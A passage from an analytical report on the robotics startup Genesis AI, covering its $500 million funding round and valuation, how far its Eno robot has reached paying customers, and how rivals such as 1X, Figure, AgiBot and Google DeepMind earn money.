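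Selling both products could also create a conflict of interest. A robot maker that licensed GENE would buy its most important component from a competitor and might have to share data on how its machines perform. It could reasonably worry that Eno would get improvements first. Genesis AI has not named a robot maker that uses GENE, and its announcements since June have focused on Eno.

### The $500 million funding round

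On 17 November 2026, Genesis AI announced a $500 million Series A funding round, led jointly by Khosla Ventures, Premji Invest and Eclipse. Dina (2026) had reported in July, in *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m for its robot brains*, that the company was discussing a $3 billion valuation.

The final valuation was $3.5 billion including the new cash ("post-money"), according to EconoTimes' *Genesis AI Raises $500 Million to Expand Its Robot Business* (2026). Investors therefore valued the existing company at $3 billion, which would match the July figure if that figure excluded the new money. If all $500 million bought new shares, the investors in this round received about 14% of the company.

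The other investors include Nvidia, AMD Ventures, Samsung Next, Ericsson, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and accounts that the asset manager T. Rowe Price advises. Eric Schmidt and Xavier Niel invested again, and Zach Kirkhorn, a former Tesla chief financial officer, also took part. Some investors could gain in other ways if Genesis AI grows. Nvidia, for example, supplies the robot's computing chips.

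Zhou said the company would spend the money on producing more Eno robots, collecting more data, training its models and improving how the robot handles objects. EconoTimes reports that it also plans to hire researchers and engineers. The company has not said how it will divide the money between research and production, which would suggest whether it thinks the robot is already good enough or still needs work.

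The $3.5 billion valuation depends almost entirely on future sales. If investors eventually valued the company at ten times its annual revenue, it would need revenue of $350 million a year to justify that figure. At a hypothetical $50,000 per robot per year, that would take 7,000 robots in use. By November, Genesis AI had only a small number in customer tests.

### Whether Eno has reached paying customers

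In June Genesis AI said it planned to begin production and "targeted customer deployments" by the end of 2026. Manufacturers, logistics companies and laboratories would come first, then hotels and hospitals, and finally homes and outdoor work. Particle.news' *Genesis AI Unveils Eno, Wheeled General‑Purpose Robot* (2026) described the immediate goals as factory pilots and small-scale production.

Eno is somewhere between a prototype and a product, according to the newest reports. In mid-November, Marchandon and Sterling reported that Genesis AI was testing a small number of robots with customers and expected a wider rollout in 2027. They did not say whether those customers were paying. Some may have been, since companies sometimes pay for tests, but a paid test is not an order for robots that must do a job every day.

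The company could fairly say it met its June target if "targeted deployments" includes these tests. But buyers usually take "deployment" to mean more than that. A robot that works at a customer's site for an afternoon with two Genesis AI engineers beside it hasn't replaced any labour.

Few deployment sites are known. A company photograph in The Robot Report shows Eno moving boxes in a warehouse in Sunnyvale, California, without naming the operator. The photograph can't show how long the robot was there. The LG CNS agreement names the United States but no particular factory.

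In June, eWeek said buyers still needed to know the names of customers and the robot's price, payload, safety-check results and endurance over a full shift. Forbes has reported a provisional payload, and LG CNS is at least a named partner. The November reports on the funding round give no price, revenue, safety results or working hours.

Popa describes Eno as a cheaper alternative to humanoids, but outsiders can't check this because Genesis AI hasn't published a price. Wheels save the cost of powered legs, but two hands with 20 motors each are expensive to build. The commercial hands most similar to Genesis AI's have sold for about $16,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, a pair would cost $32,000 to $100,000 before adding the arms, tower, computer and base. Genesis AI may build its own hands for much less.

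### How rivals make money

Google DeepMind has kept closer to the plan that Genesis AI announced in July 2025, developing the models and leaving the robots to others. In July 2026 it made its robot reasoning model, which plans tasks and communicates with people, available through its public developer service. Only early-access partners could use the models that control movement. This approach avoids the cost of factories and repairs, and it lets one model learn from many kinds of machine. But Google DeepMind can't redesign a partner's hand if the hand limits the result.

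By contrast, the household robot maker 1X sells a complete robot at a public price. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that customers could preorder Neo for $20,000 or rent it for $499 a month, with a six-month minimum. Renting costs as much as buying after about 40 months. At the same rent, a contract of three to five years, like those Sun described, would bring Genesis AI about $18,000 to $30,000 per robot, which is probably too little for an industrial robot that needs engineers to set it up. Neo also still needed help with its chores, even though it had a public price.

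Figure is a closer match for Genesis AI's current strategy because it also develops both the robot and the model, but its robots have legs and a human shape. Popa puts Figure's value at $39 billion, about 11 times what Genesis AI was worth after its November round. Investors have therefore bet far more on the humanoid form. Genesis AI does have the advantage of needing to sell far fewer robots to justify its valuation.

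AgiBot, which sells complete robots, has published stronger evidence of sustained work than Genesis AI has, from its tests in the tablet factory and the convenience store. Those jobs required less finger skill than taping cables or cracking eggs. But a factory manager choosing a robot for 2027 can see AgiBot's machines work through a shift, which Genesis AI has not yet shown with Eno.
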